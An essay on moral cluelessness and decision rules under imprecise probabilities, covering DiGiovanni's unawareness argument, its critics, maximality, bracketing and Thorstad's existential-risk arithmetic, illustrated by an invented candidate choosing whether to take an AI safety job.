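Anthony DiGiovanni has drawn a much more sweeping conclusion. He set out his argument in 2025 in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a series of posts, and restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It concerns impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The argument has three premises:

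1. **Normative.** To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that it has higher expected value in a broad sense. That means expecting that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher value.
2. **Conceptual.** If a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank either act above the other, or to rank them equally.
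3. **Empirical.** People's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. Greaves limits the problem to choices where the reasons conflict, so she would still help an old lady across the road. But DiGiovanni thinks that people are probably clueless at present about how any two acts compare.

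DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and others have occurred to people only in outline. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers an enormous variety of futures, some far worse than others. In a normal gamble, the bettor can describe every outcome but doesn't know which will happen. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can weigh vague possibilities against each other just as they weigh uncertain ones. DiGiovanni answers that impartial values apply to detailed outcomes, so someone who can't specify the outcomes has no definite values to weigh.

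He thinks people can still trust their intuitions under these conditions where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Some of the candidate's near links meet this standard, since managers have hired many people and seen how they did. Her far links don't, because nobody has seen how a superintelligence develops or what a civilisation spread across space would do. DiGiovanni adds possible interactions with other universes to these unknowns.

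### Conclusions that later turned round

DiGiovanni's evidence for the empirical premise includes the history of effective altruism. People in the movement have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of whether something was good, or showed that the stakes were on a different scale from the one they had considered. Someone who first judged bednets by the lives they save, then learned about the arguments over population, then turned to the far future would have gone through several such changes. He infers that more of these discoveries are probably on the way.

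The record is suggestive, but in his summary DiGiovanni does not count how often new considerations left the old conclusion unchanged. Reversals are memorable, so a list of them could mislead in the same way as a list of successful founders. He suggests studying fields where such discoveries have been more or less frequent, to see which forecasting methods remain reliable as the discoveries become more frequent.

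Even frequent reversals don't by themselves lead to his conclusion. As an invented example, suppose five important considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reversing the verdict. Today's verdict is correct if an even number of them reverse it, which has a probability of about 54 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance, the probability is about 80 percent. So long as each reversal is less likely than not, the probability stays above one half, however many considerations remain. That justifies holding the verdict with very low confidence rather than having no view.

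To justify having no view rather than a low-confidence one, DiGiovanni needs to show that people can't trust even this weak lean towards today's verdict. He argues that the known considerations aren't a representative sample, for instance because people tend to pursue ideas they find interesting. If that bias is strong enough, the undiscovered considerations might mostly favour the opposite verdict. Expected value also depends on the size of the possible good and harm, so a job with a 54 percent chance of doing good is still a bad bet if the harm in the other cases would be twice as large.

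Ben West (2026) interprets the same history differently in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. When an argument about animals changed his estimate, he already had the relevant facts but hadn't combined them. He therefore treats his estimates as interim results of an unfinished calculation. If he is right, a reversal shows that an estimate was unfinished, which is a weaker criticism than saying it had no basis.

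### Objections to the normative premise

Some critics say that no two options are really incomparable, because people always have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. A job candidate with a deadline has to answer yes or no, but the deadline isn't evidence about the job's effects.

Others say that rules of thumb can guide people without any estimate of expected value. DiGiovanni replies that a rule such as "support careful companies" gives an impartial reason only if there are grounds to think that following it leads to better consequences overall. He seems right, because a rule that worked for charities or hospitals may not work for AI companies.

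The philosopher Richard Chappell, among others, objects that some acts are plainly better than others, and that this is more certain than any premise of a philosophical argument. So if an argument implies that saving a child's life is no better for the world than letting the child die, people should reject one of its premises. DiGiovanni answers that people can't directly see which act has better total consequences, because that depends on an immensely complicated sum. An intuition about the total is only as good as the person's grasp of what goes into it. He also says that saving the child can be clearly right for reasons other than its total consequences. Even if Chappell is right, his objection won't help the candidate much, because well-informed people disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies do good or harm, so nobody can claim that the answer is plain.

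Another objection to leaving options unranked comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), who argues that people with gaps in their preferences can end up with a sure loss. Suppose the candidate prefers the safety job with a research budget to the same job without one, but can't rank either against a job in pandemic prevention. She starts with the safety job that has the budget and swaps it for the pandemic job, since she has no preference against doing so. She then swaps the pandemic job for the safety job without the budget, for the same reason. She now has a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

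She could avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. DiGiovanni points out that Gustafsson rules this out by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what someone should choose at each stage depends only on what is still ahead of them. He finds that principle much less plausible than his own premise. Someone who thinks past choices should never affect a present one will disagree.

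Caspar Hare (2010) and Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2025) raise a different problem, which DiGiovanni describes as a conflict with principles of deference. Roughly, people should defer to the preferences they would have if they knew more. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two sealed envelopes holds the contract for the safety job and which holds the one for the pandemic job, and someone then added £100 to the left envelope. The candidate should prefer the left envelope, because both are equally likely to hold either contract and the left one also holds £100. Yet she knows that whichever contract she learned was in it, she would no longer prefer it, because £100 is too little to settle which job is better. Her present preference therefore conflicts with the one she would have if she knew more.

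DiGiovanni replies that neither this argument nor Gustafsson's involves comparing the consequences of the two jobs. Even if they showed that she ought to have a complete ranking, they would give no evidence that the safety job belongs at the top of it. This is a good answer to anyone who hoped to use them to defend a particular career, but a weaker defence of his own view, because he still has to explain why a rational person may break principles that many philosophers find compelling. He acknowledges that his original series doesn't address the deference objection directly.

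### Objections to giving up the best guess

Some critics suspect that people who reject precise numbers are just uncomfortable committing to one. DiGiovanni replies that the problem is arbitrariness, not discomfort. The candidate, for example, could easily pick either of the two neutral ways of treating a speed-up between 1 and 30 in a million, but would have no reason to pick one over the other.

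Another defence of precise numbers, from a critic named Lewis, is that people who settle on precise estimates and try to maximise expected value make better decisions than people who don't. DiGiovanni argues that this is circular, because comparing the two groups requires scoring their decisions, and he thinks the scoring relies either on expected value or on a precise probability distribution over the problems they might face. This reply is less convincing for near links, where people can score decisions by what happened. Forecasting tournaments score forecasts this way, and the winners give precise probabilities. But no one can score decisions by their total consequences.

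Lewis also argues that intuitions need only be slightly better than chance. Forecasters have a record of beating chance on hard political questions, and judging an act's long-run effects involves similar thinking, so a best guess about those effects should also be better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records are weak evidence in favour of such guesses. But he cites the biases in which ideas occur to people and the results of explicit models as evidence against them, and says it is unclear how to weigh the two sides. If someone claims to have a better-than-chance intuition about the weighing, he asks what supports that intuition.

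The forecasting studies in the previous section partly support both sides. Tetlock's forecasters kept some skill over 25 years, but they were predicting events. Bernard and Schoenegger's forecasters predicted effects, which is closer to the candidate's task, and they didn't consistently beat simple benchmarks. Neither study tested whether anyone can tell if an act is good or bad in total, and it is hard to see how a study could. Lewis's claim that forecasting skill carries over to that judgement therefore rests on analogy, as does any claim that it doesn't.

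### Do the unknown effects cancel?

The most common reply to unawareness is that people don't know whether the unknown consequences are good or bad on balance, so they should treat them as cancelling out in expectation. MacAskill gives this reply for the effects of changing who is born, the effects Greaves had in mind when she discussed simple cluelessness. The correction for noisy estimates in the previous section relies on a similar assumption when it uses a prior centred on zero.

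DiGiovanni argues that the symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers a new consideration. Suppose the candidate learns that work on making AI models safer also makes them easier to sell. She now has some reason to suspect that safety work helps the business in other ways, so the unknown effects no longer look evenly balanced. But she may also have read about a safety team whose findings led a regulator to act, which suggests undiscovered benefits. She then has evidence on both sides, and nothing shows that it balances exactly.

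Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, called this good news, because people who discover which way their estimates are biased can correct them and stop being clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests several different corrections and leaves the overall one unclear, which isn't the same as suggesting no correction. The disagreement is again about imprecise credences. Readers who think unclear evidence should always lead to a particular number will side with Rahman, and those who think it can leave a range will side with DiGiovanni.

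The critic Ngo objects that ordinary decisions have the same problems. People choosing where to live can't foresee every consequence, but nobody thinks this leaves them clueless about where to live. DiGiovanni replies that the amount of unawareness matters. A comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and everyday comparisons usually don't. The test is reasonable, but applying it requires judging how much the missing details could matter, and nobody can inspect details they haven't thought of. The candidate can be fairly sure that predicting her first year at the company passes the test and that predicting the year 3000 fails it. The test is much less help with effects ten or twenty years away, when many people expect the most important decisions about AI to be made.

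### What the critics of 2026 added

The Effective Altruism Forum invited essays criticising the argument and published a selection in August 2026, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays were submitted. The judges, DiGiovanni and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, gave prizes to three essays but withheld the main prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only modest evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni wrote it and another judge had worked with him on related ideas.

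In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), which won first place, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences for the sake of argument and tries to show that some impartial preferences are justified anyway. To illustrate this with the invented example, suppose the candidate could also campaign to slow AI down, and that campaigning does good in exactly the cases where the job does harm. The table gives the reduction in risk, in millionths.

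| Option | If the speed-up is 4 in a million | If the speed-up is 12 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safety job | 3 | −1 |
| Campaign to slow AI down | −1 | 3 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the job and the campaign | 1 | 1 |

She can't rank the job against the campaign, or either of them against doing neither. But tossing a coin to choose between them has a higher expected value than doing neither, at either speed-up figure and at any figure in between. She therefore has an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss, which contradicts the claim that such reasons never exist. Thornley recommends ruling out options that aren't best on any reasonable set of probabilities, and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one set.

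Clifton called the argument neat but doubted that anyone could identify such options in real life. The table works because it gives exact numbers for every option, and DiGiovanni's empirical premise is that people don't have such numbers. Clifton also thinks that being best on one set of probabilities is very weak support for an option, and he wouldn't let it override other moral views. For example, continuing to work at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities but terrible on another that favours leaving to push for a pause. Thornley's argument works better as a challenge to DiGiovanni's conclusion than as a defence of any career, because it doesn't rule out either the job or the campaign.

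Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, thinks that preferences should come in degrees, so that a single set of probabilities favouring the other option can't turn a clear preference into no preference. Clifton found the idea new and interesting, but worried that the edges of people's ranges are too vague for anyone to calculate the degrees. In *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, James Aitchison (2026) agrees that unknown consequences are a serious problem for impartial altruism, but thinks that judging acts by their effect on total welfare makes a hard task harder. He would begin instead with the reasons for and against the particular act.

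Aitchison's proposal concerns a part of the argument that DiGiovanni himself considers unsettled. He says he is relatively confused about what standard limited human beings should use if they can't calculate expected values, and about when a best guess is good enough, yet his normative premise assumes an answer. He hasn't shown that his standard is the only one available, though critics haven't yet produced a better one that the judges accept. The conflict with principles of deference and the difficulty of saying where ordinary judgement stops working are also unresolved. DiGiovanni does have a strong reply to the claim that unknown effects simply cancel, at least where there are specific reasons on both sides.

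### What a career choice can still rest on

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, the candidate can't justify taking the job by its expected effect on future generations, and her critics can't object that it will make the long-run future worse. If she cares specifically about people alive today, she has fewer unknown consequences to consider, but she still has to decide whether the job makes a catastrophe in their lifetimes more or less likely.

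DiGiovanni stresses that other moral reasons remain, such as avoiding dishonesty and acting with compassion. The candidate could act on such reasons without forecasting the long-run effects of her choice. She could turn the job down because it would require her to mislead the public about the company's products, or because she thinks it wrong to help build something reckless, whatever the result. She could accept it because she has promised to support a colleague's work there.

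It is harder to say whether ordinary reasons for helping people still hold when the long-run effects are unknown. Toby Tremlett's *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes a contest judge who thinks any plausible moral view must give some weight to consequences. Other things being equal, people should save two drowning children rather than one. But each rescue has countless later effects, so a moral view that counts consequences at all needs some way to keep the unknown ones from overwhelming the rest. One proposal, *bracketing*, is to set aside the consequences about which a person is clueless. The next section covers it with the other decision rules.

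*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* initially recommended spreading the risk, for example by earning money to donate to several causes or working for organisations that support many of them. A commenter pointed out that this makes sense only for someone who thinks AI safety work is at least slightly good in expectation, because someone who is truly clueless about a cause has no impartial reason to give it even a small share. The author conceded being clueless and said they would lean towards causes with shorter chains of effects, such as caring for family or local animals, but admitted that these also have unpredictable consequences.

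People who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion have to decide which premise to reject, because the choice affects what they should do. Someone who rejects the normative premise and ignores consequences that nobody can assess should arguably work on near-term problems. Someone who rejects the conceptual premise and trusts best guesses has to include strange and speculative considerations in those guesses, and may find that they count against a popular career. Someone who accepts both premises but thinks that cautious acts escape the problem might save money until the situation is clearer, although it is unclear whether waiting and learning would help.

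DiGiovanni also thinks the argument should change how people describe their reasons. One person may work on AI risk because they have weighed everything and expect the work to do good. Another may do the same job with no idea whether it does good, because nobody has offered them anything better. He expects the second person to be more open to switching when a better option comes along.

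## Choosing a rule when probabilities cannot be pinned down

Someone who holds a range of probabilities can't simply take the option with the highest expected value, because each option has a range of expected values. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several other rules, and people with the same evidence can end up choosing different careers depending on which rule they use.

To compare the rules, suppose the candidate could also found an organisation that trains safety researchers for AI companies, or take a policy job in government. She takes seriously two views of how much danger speeding up AI adds: a little on view A, and three times as much on view B. Allowing for her 0.5 chance of getting in, the company role adds an expected danger of 2 in a million on view A and 6 on view B. Its expected benefit is 5 in a million on both views, so the net effects are 3 and −1. The table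 shows how much each option would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in millionths, with a minus sign for an increase. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | View A | View B | Expected value at 50/50 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company role | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Found an organisation | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Policy job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| No change of career | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose also that she has no evidence about which view is right, so she can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 for view A. Few people are that ignorant, but the assumption makes it easy to see how the rules differ.

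### Guessing anyway

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't single out one set of probabilities, but still thinks policymakers should guess the probabilities and maximise expected value. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes his advice: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". If the candidate gives each view a probability of one half, she should found the organisation, which has an expected value of 1.5, against 1 for the company role and 0.75 for the policy job. This method uses every number in the first two columns and always gives an answer.

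The best choice can depend on a guess that nobody can defend. Founding is best if the probability of view A is above about 0.41, and the policy job is best if it is below that. A candidate who guesses 0.5 and another who guesses 0.4 should choose different careers, although neither has any evidence against the other's figure. If the probability is only 0.2, founding the organisation increases the risk by 1.2 in a million. Mogensen and Thorstad think much of the interest in alternatives comes from the worry that the best option on someone's best guess may be catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence leaves open.

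### Worst cases and missed opportunities

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule she would choose the policy job, which still does 0.5 of good on view B, while the company role and the organisation do harm. With a narrower range of probabilities, she would compare each option's lowest expected value within that range. If view A had a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, the lowest values would be 0.2 for the company role, −0.3 for founding the organisation and 0.65 for the policy job, so she would still choose the policy job.

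Maximin needs no probabilities beyond the range, and it suits someone who mainly wants to avoid making things worse. But it considers only the worst case. Even if founding the organisation reduced the risk by 6,000 in a million on view A instead of 6, maximin would still pick the policy job. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that rationality may allow such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also cites a result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that maximin can require people to pay to avoid free information.

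*Minimax regret* takes missed opportunities into account. An option's regret on a given view is the difference between its result and the best result available on that view. The best result is 6 on view A and 0.5 on view B, so the company role has a regret of 3 on view A and 1.5 on view B. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the company role. It appeals to people who would be as sorry to waste a great opportunity as to do harm.

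However, adding an option that the candidate wouldn't take can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose someone offers her a reckless project that would reduce the risk by 12 on view A but increase it by 10 on view B. The largest regrets are now 9 for the company role, 6 for founding, 11 for the policy job and 10.5 for the reckless project. The rule rejects the reckless project, but it now recommends founding the organisation instead of taking the company role, although she has learned nothing new about either.

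### Only ruling options out

A more cautious rule, *maximality*, rejects any option that has a lower expected value than some other option at every probability in the range, and permits the rest. Staying in her present career is rejected because the policy job is better on both views. The other three options are all permissible, since none of them is better than another at every probability.

Mogensen defends maximality mainly because it doesn't produce a preference where the evidence supports none. He applies it to a choice between the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 each, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. When he wrote, GiveWell estimated that bednets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The uncertain effects on population that Greaves described make this comparison harder than it looks. Mogensen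 adds that these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and that even a tiny change could outweigh the lives saved.

Mogensen thinks the evidence on these effects is so unclear that a reasonable range of probabilities includes some that favour the wishes. Maximality therefore doesn't require an impartial donor to prefer either bednets or wishes. He admits that he can't prove the range must be that wide, and relies partly on intuition. He also doubts that work aimed directly at the far future would escape the problem, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims and little prospect of getting any. So on his view the candidate may take a long-horizon job but has no duty to.

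*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that Mogensen never directly argues that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition. However, his argument requires only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them, gives proper weight to long-run effects and accounts for how uncertain people are.

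Maximality also permits some options, such as the company role, that do not have the highest expected value for any probability. In the table, founding beats the company role when the probability of view A is above 0.4, and the policy job beats it when that probability is below about 0.43. *E-admissibility*, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. It therefore excludes both the company role and staying put.

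The candidate has a good reason to exclude the company role if she is willing to leave her choice to chance. A lottery with a 42 percent chance of founding and a 58 percent chance of the policy job has an expected value of 3.1 on view A and −0.97 on view B, which is better than the company role on both views. Thornley's coin toss in the previous section worked the same way. Once she counts such lotteries as options, maximality excludes the company role too.

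Mogensen's reply to E-admissibility uses an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time, they choose the bet whose chances they know. No single probability of drawing black supports both choices, so E-admissibility doesn't allow people to have both preferences, while maximality does. This counts in favour of maximality only if it is reasonable to avoid unknown chances, which philosophers also dispute.

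Both rules can leave people worse off over a series of choices. In a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and another bet does the reverse. Someone who accepts both is sure to gain $5. But if their probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet taken alone could have a positive or negative expected value. Under either rule they may refuse both bets, one after the other, and miss the guaranteed $5. Maximin avoids this mistake if the person plans ahead, but Mogensen thinks its pessimism is a worse fault.

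### Good enough across a wide range

Mogensen and Thorstad also object that, under maximality and E-admissibility, a single extreme probability can keep an option permissible even if nearly all the others count against it. Maximin has a similar fault, because it depends only on the most pessimistic probability. They would like a rule based on how much of the range of probabilities supports an option.

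One such rule, *robust satisficing*, is to decide what outcome would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*). The table below gives the share of the probabilities from 0 to 1 at which each of the candidate's options meets a standard.

| Standard for "good enough" | Company role | Found an organisation | Policy job | No change |
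|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value above 0 | 75 percent | 67 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| Expected value of at least 1 | 50 percent | 56 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

If she wants only to do some good, she should take the policy job. If she wants to reduce the risk by at least 1 in a million, she should found the organisation, because the policy job reaches that standard only if view A is certain. So she has to justify her standard before using the rule, and she could easily pick one that favours the career she already wanted.

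Rather than settle for an option that is "good enough", she could choose the one that is best on the largest share of the probabilities. This is roughly the *domain criterion*, proposed by the decision theorist Martin Starr. Founding is best on 59 percent of the probabilities, so Starr's rule would pick it. But suppose she also considers a larger organisation that would achieve 7 on view A and −4.5 on view B. The original organisation is now best on only 19 percent of the probabilities and the larger one on 40 percent, while the policy job is best on 41 percent. Adding a second organisation to her options has therefore switched the rule's choice from founding to the policy job.

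Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With the standard set at 1, the original organisation still meets it under 56 percent of the probabilities and the larger one under 52 percent, so the addition doesn't change the decision.

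A harder objection is that measuring shares of the range may bring back the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. If the candidate treats every probability of view A as equally likely to be correct, the average is one half, and she is back to the best guess that favours founding. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. Her evidence may not support any single number, in which case the range isn't a list of candidates for the one correct probability. The shares would then measure how broadly an option is supported, not how likely it is to succeed. They aren't sure how convincing this answer is. It is also much less plausible when someone counts possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

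### Robust decision making

Policy analysts who recommend robustness spend more effort on finding better options than on the final rule. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes methods that use computers to test strategies against many plausible futures, with the aim of improving decisions rather than predictions.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method through a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked when governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which people's decisions about energy affect the economy and each other's later decisions, then chose to compare taxes, subsidies, and both together. They used data and theory to limit the model's inputs to plausible ranges. This still left far too many combinations to examine, so they used a search program to select 1,611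 to represent the rest.

Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret as those inputs varied. The combination could beat taxes alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies improved with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. They also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy, without claiming to know the right ones. The last step in such a study is to search the full range of cases for those in which the recommended policy fails. Analysts can then change the policy and repeat the process. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defences, where an early round of analysis might suggest an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered.

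The candidate can do a simple version of this without a computer. Founding the organisation fails on view B, so she should ask why. Suppose most of the harm comes from trainees who go on to build more capable models instead of making them safer. If she trained only people who test models for dangerous behaviour, the organisation might achieve 4 on view A and −0.5 on view B. It would then be better than the company role on both views and have the highest expected value at even odds (1.75). Its largest regret (2) would also be the smallest of any option. Maximin would still pick the policy job, but improving an option has helped her more than arguing about which rule to use.

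There is little evidence that robust decision making leads to better long-run results. Lempert and his colleagues accept that the method must be tested, and researchers have studied how decision makers use it and what they think of it. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too new for anyone to have seen its long-run effects. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether the rule seems reasonable. The method is also limited by the candidate's list of plausible views, since she can't test an option against a view she hasn't thought of.

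### Simple rules of thumb

All these rules take time to apply, and nobody could use them for every decision that might affect the distant future. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish two problems for people who have no idea about the long-run effects of their choices. They might be unable to decide at all, or they might have to spend unreasonable effort on even trivial decisions.

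Their solution separates substantive rationality, which concerns what someone chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they choose. A person who cannot tell which option is best for the far future can still decide sensibly by using a heuristic, or rule of thumb. With tallying, a well-known heuristic, the candidate would list what matters in a job, count the points on which each job is better, and take the job with the higher count. Simple rules like this can sometimes predict better than complicated ones, because complicated rules can mistake noise in a small set of past cases for a real pattern.

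People usually learn that a heuristic works by using it where they can see the results. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why success in such cases should carry over to the very long run. Holden Karnofsky has observed that following common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results, but the paper replies that this evidence comes from much smaller scales. That objection is persuasive against the claim that a heuristic will improve the far future. It is less persuasive against Thorstad and Mogensen's narrower claim that people can decide rationally without working out those effects. A heuristic could therefore help the candidate choose between two similar jobs without spending months on the decision, but it wouldn't show that either job reduces the risk of catastrophe.

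### Setting aside what nobody can assess

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to act without assessing every effect. A decision-maker would *bracket*, or set aside, the people for whom it is unclear which option is better, and decide by the effects on everyone else.

They illustrate this with Mogensen's two charities, using invented numbers. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30 percent if the donor funds a wish, but could be anything from 30 to 80 percent if the donor funds bednets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and somewhere between −60 and 15 for the bednets, so neither is clearly better. If the donor sets future generations aside, the bednets are better, which is the answer most people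 expect.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of the rule. *Bottom-up bracketing* compares the options for each person separately and sets aside everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. This can favour an option that is certain to do less good in total. Suppose Ann gets 1 unit from option X and nothing from option Y. With unknown odds, either X gives Ben 10 units and Y gives Carol 20, or X gives Carol 10 and Y gives Ben 20. In both cases Y does more good in total, by 20 units to 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and picks X because it is better for Ann.

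*Top-down bracketing* avoids this by using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. The total for Ann, Ben and Carol is clearly higher under Y, so it picks Y. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a later essay, defends the bottom-up version as a response to cluelessness that centres on individual people.

Either version can rank three options in a circle, because each comparison may set aside different people. Someone who followed these rankings could make a series of trades that guarantees a loss, much as in Gustafsson's argument. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues would first discard any plan that is clearly worse in total than another, then bracket only among the remaining plans. They aren't confident this is the best solution, and suspect it may lead to bad choices when someone could gather more information first.

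Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people usually know more about their actions' effects on those alive now than on future generations. Greaves and MacAskill would reply that people aren't that ignorant, and that no reasonable range of probabilities goes as low as the sceptic's 0.001 lives per $100 for work on AI risk. Kollin and colleagues think this is too confident, since efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

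A commenter under *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that AI may kill the people who receive bednets, so a donor can't set AI risk aside just by ignoring future generations. For the company role, bracketing may even set aside most people alive today, because the candidate doesn't know whether the job makes them safer (view A) or less safe (view B). Any clear effect on a much smaller group could then determine the choice.

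Suppose the job pays an extra $45,000 a year, which she would give to a bednet charity. At $4,500 per life saved, her donations would save about ten children a year. For the children who sleep under the nets, the protection matters far more than a change of a few in a million in the risk of catastrophe, so the job is clearly better for them. If nothing else about the job is clear, both versions of bracketing imply that she should take it. Yet on view B, taking it would lead to 8,000 more expected deaths among people alive today. Kollin and colleagues could answer that on view A it would save an expected 24,000 lives, and that she has no idea which view is right. Even so, it's hard to accept that she should decide whether to work at an AI company on the basis of her donations alone.

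### What each rule requires her to know

The rules also differ in how much evidence they need, which matters because the evidence about far links is so poor. The last rule in the table below is to look for an option that does some good on every plausible view.

| Rule | Choice in the example | What the candidate needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a best guess | Found the organisation | A probability for view A, and the size of every effect |
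| Maximin | Policy job | The size of each option's worst effect |
| Minimax regret | Company role | The size of every effect, and a full list of options |
| Maximality | Anything except no change | For each pair of options, whether one is better across the whole range |
| E-admissibility | Founding or the policy job | The size of every effect, and the range of probabilities |
| Robust satisficing | Policy job or founding | A standard, and the probabilities at which each option meets it |
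| Positive on every view | Policy job | Whether each option does good or harm on each view |

The rule in the last row requires her to know only the direction of each effect, so it is much less sensitive to mistakes about size. If the harm from founding on view B were 4.5 instead of 3, the best guess at even odds would switch from founding to the company role. The policy job would still be the only option that does good on both views, and would remain so even if its benefits were a tenth of what she thought.

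The rule needs little evidence, but it ignores how much good an option does. It would reject a job that did enormous good on view A and a trivial amount of harm on view B. It can also fail to recommend anything. If she also took seriously a third view, on which government regulation mostly drives AI development towards less careful companies, the policy job might do harm on that view, and she would have no option that is positive on every view. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, people can't even know whether an act's total effect on the long-run future is good or bad.

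The candidate's evidence does not determine which of these rules she should adopt, and each of the three new careers ranks first under at least one of them. If she does the calculations first and chooses the rule afterwards, she can justify whichever career she already preferred. She should therefore decide how much weight to give to worst cases, missed opportunities and best guesses before she sees which career each rule ranks first.

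## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

In the candidate's invented example, her net effect is to cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a million. That would save 24,000 lives in expectation if she counts only people alive today, or 300 million if she uses Thornley's figure of 10^14 future lives. With stakes this large, a tiny chance of helping can outweigh any ordinary good deed, so she should check the number of future lives before she worries about the size of the chance.

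### Checking the size of the future

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

He first criticises them for treating a cut in risk as if it lasted forever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, and concludes that lowering the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This is correct only if the risk being lowered is the total over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average below about 2 in a million per century, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People today can reduce the risk in their own century but have little control over the risk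 a thousand centuries from now.

The calculations also leave out background risk. If a research programme prevents an extinction-level pandemic, something else may still wipe humanity out a century later. Finally, the calculations assume that the population stays near the number the Earth could support, but demographers expect it to peak this century and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

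He tests the first two corrections on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what $250 billion of biosecurity spending would achieve if it cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 percent of its current level. They assumed a population of 10 billion for a million years, or 10^16 years of life. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2 percent a century, the spending would save 0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 2 trillion life-years, at about 12 cents each.

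If the total risk from all causes is 20 percent a century, humanity can expect about five more centuries. Permanently cutting this risk by 0.02 percentage points extends that to 5.005 centuries. The extra 0.005 centuries contain 5 billion life-years, which cost $50 each. If the cut lasts for only one century, the gain is a fifth as large.

| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $0.12 |
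| Total risk of 20 percent a century | $50 |
| The cut in risk also lasts only one century | $250 |
| At most 30 billion more people are also born | At least $450 |

Thorstad treats population separately, so the last row extends his calculation. It assumes future people live 80 years each and adds the remaining years of those alive now. For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per life-year.

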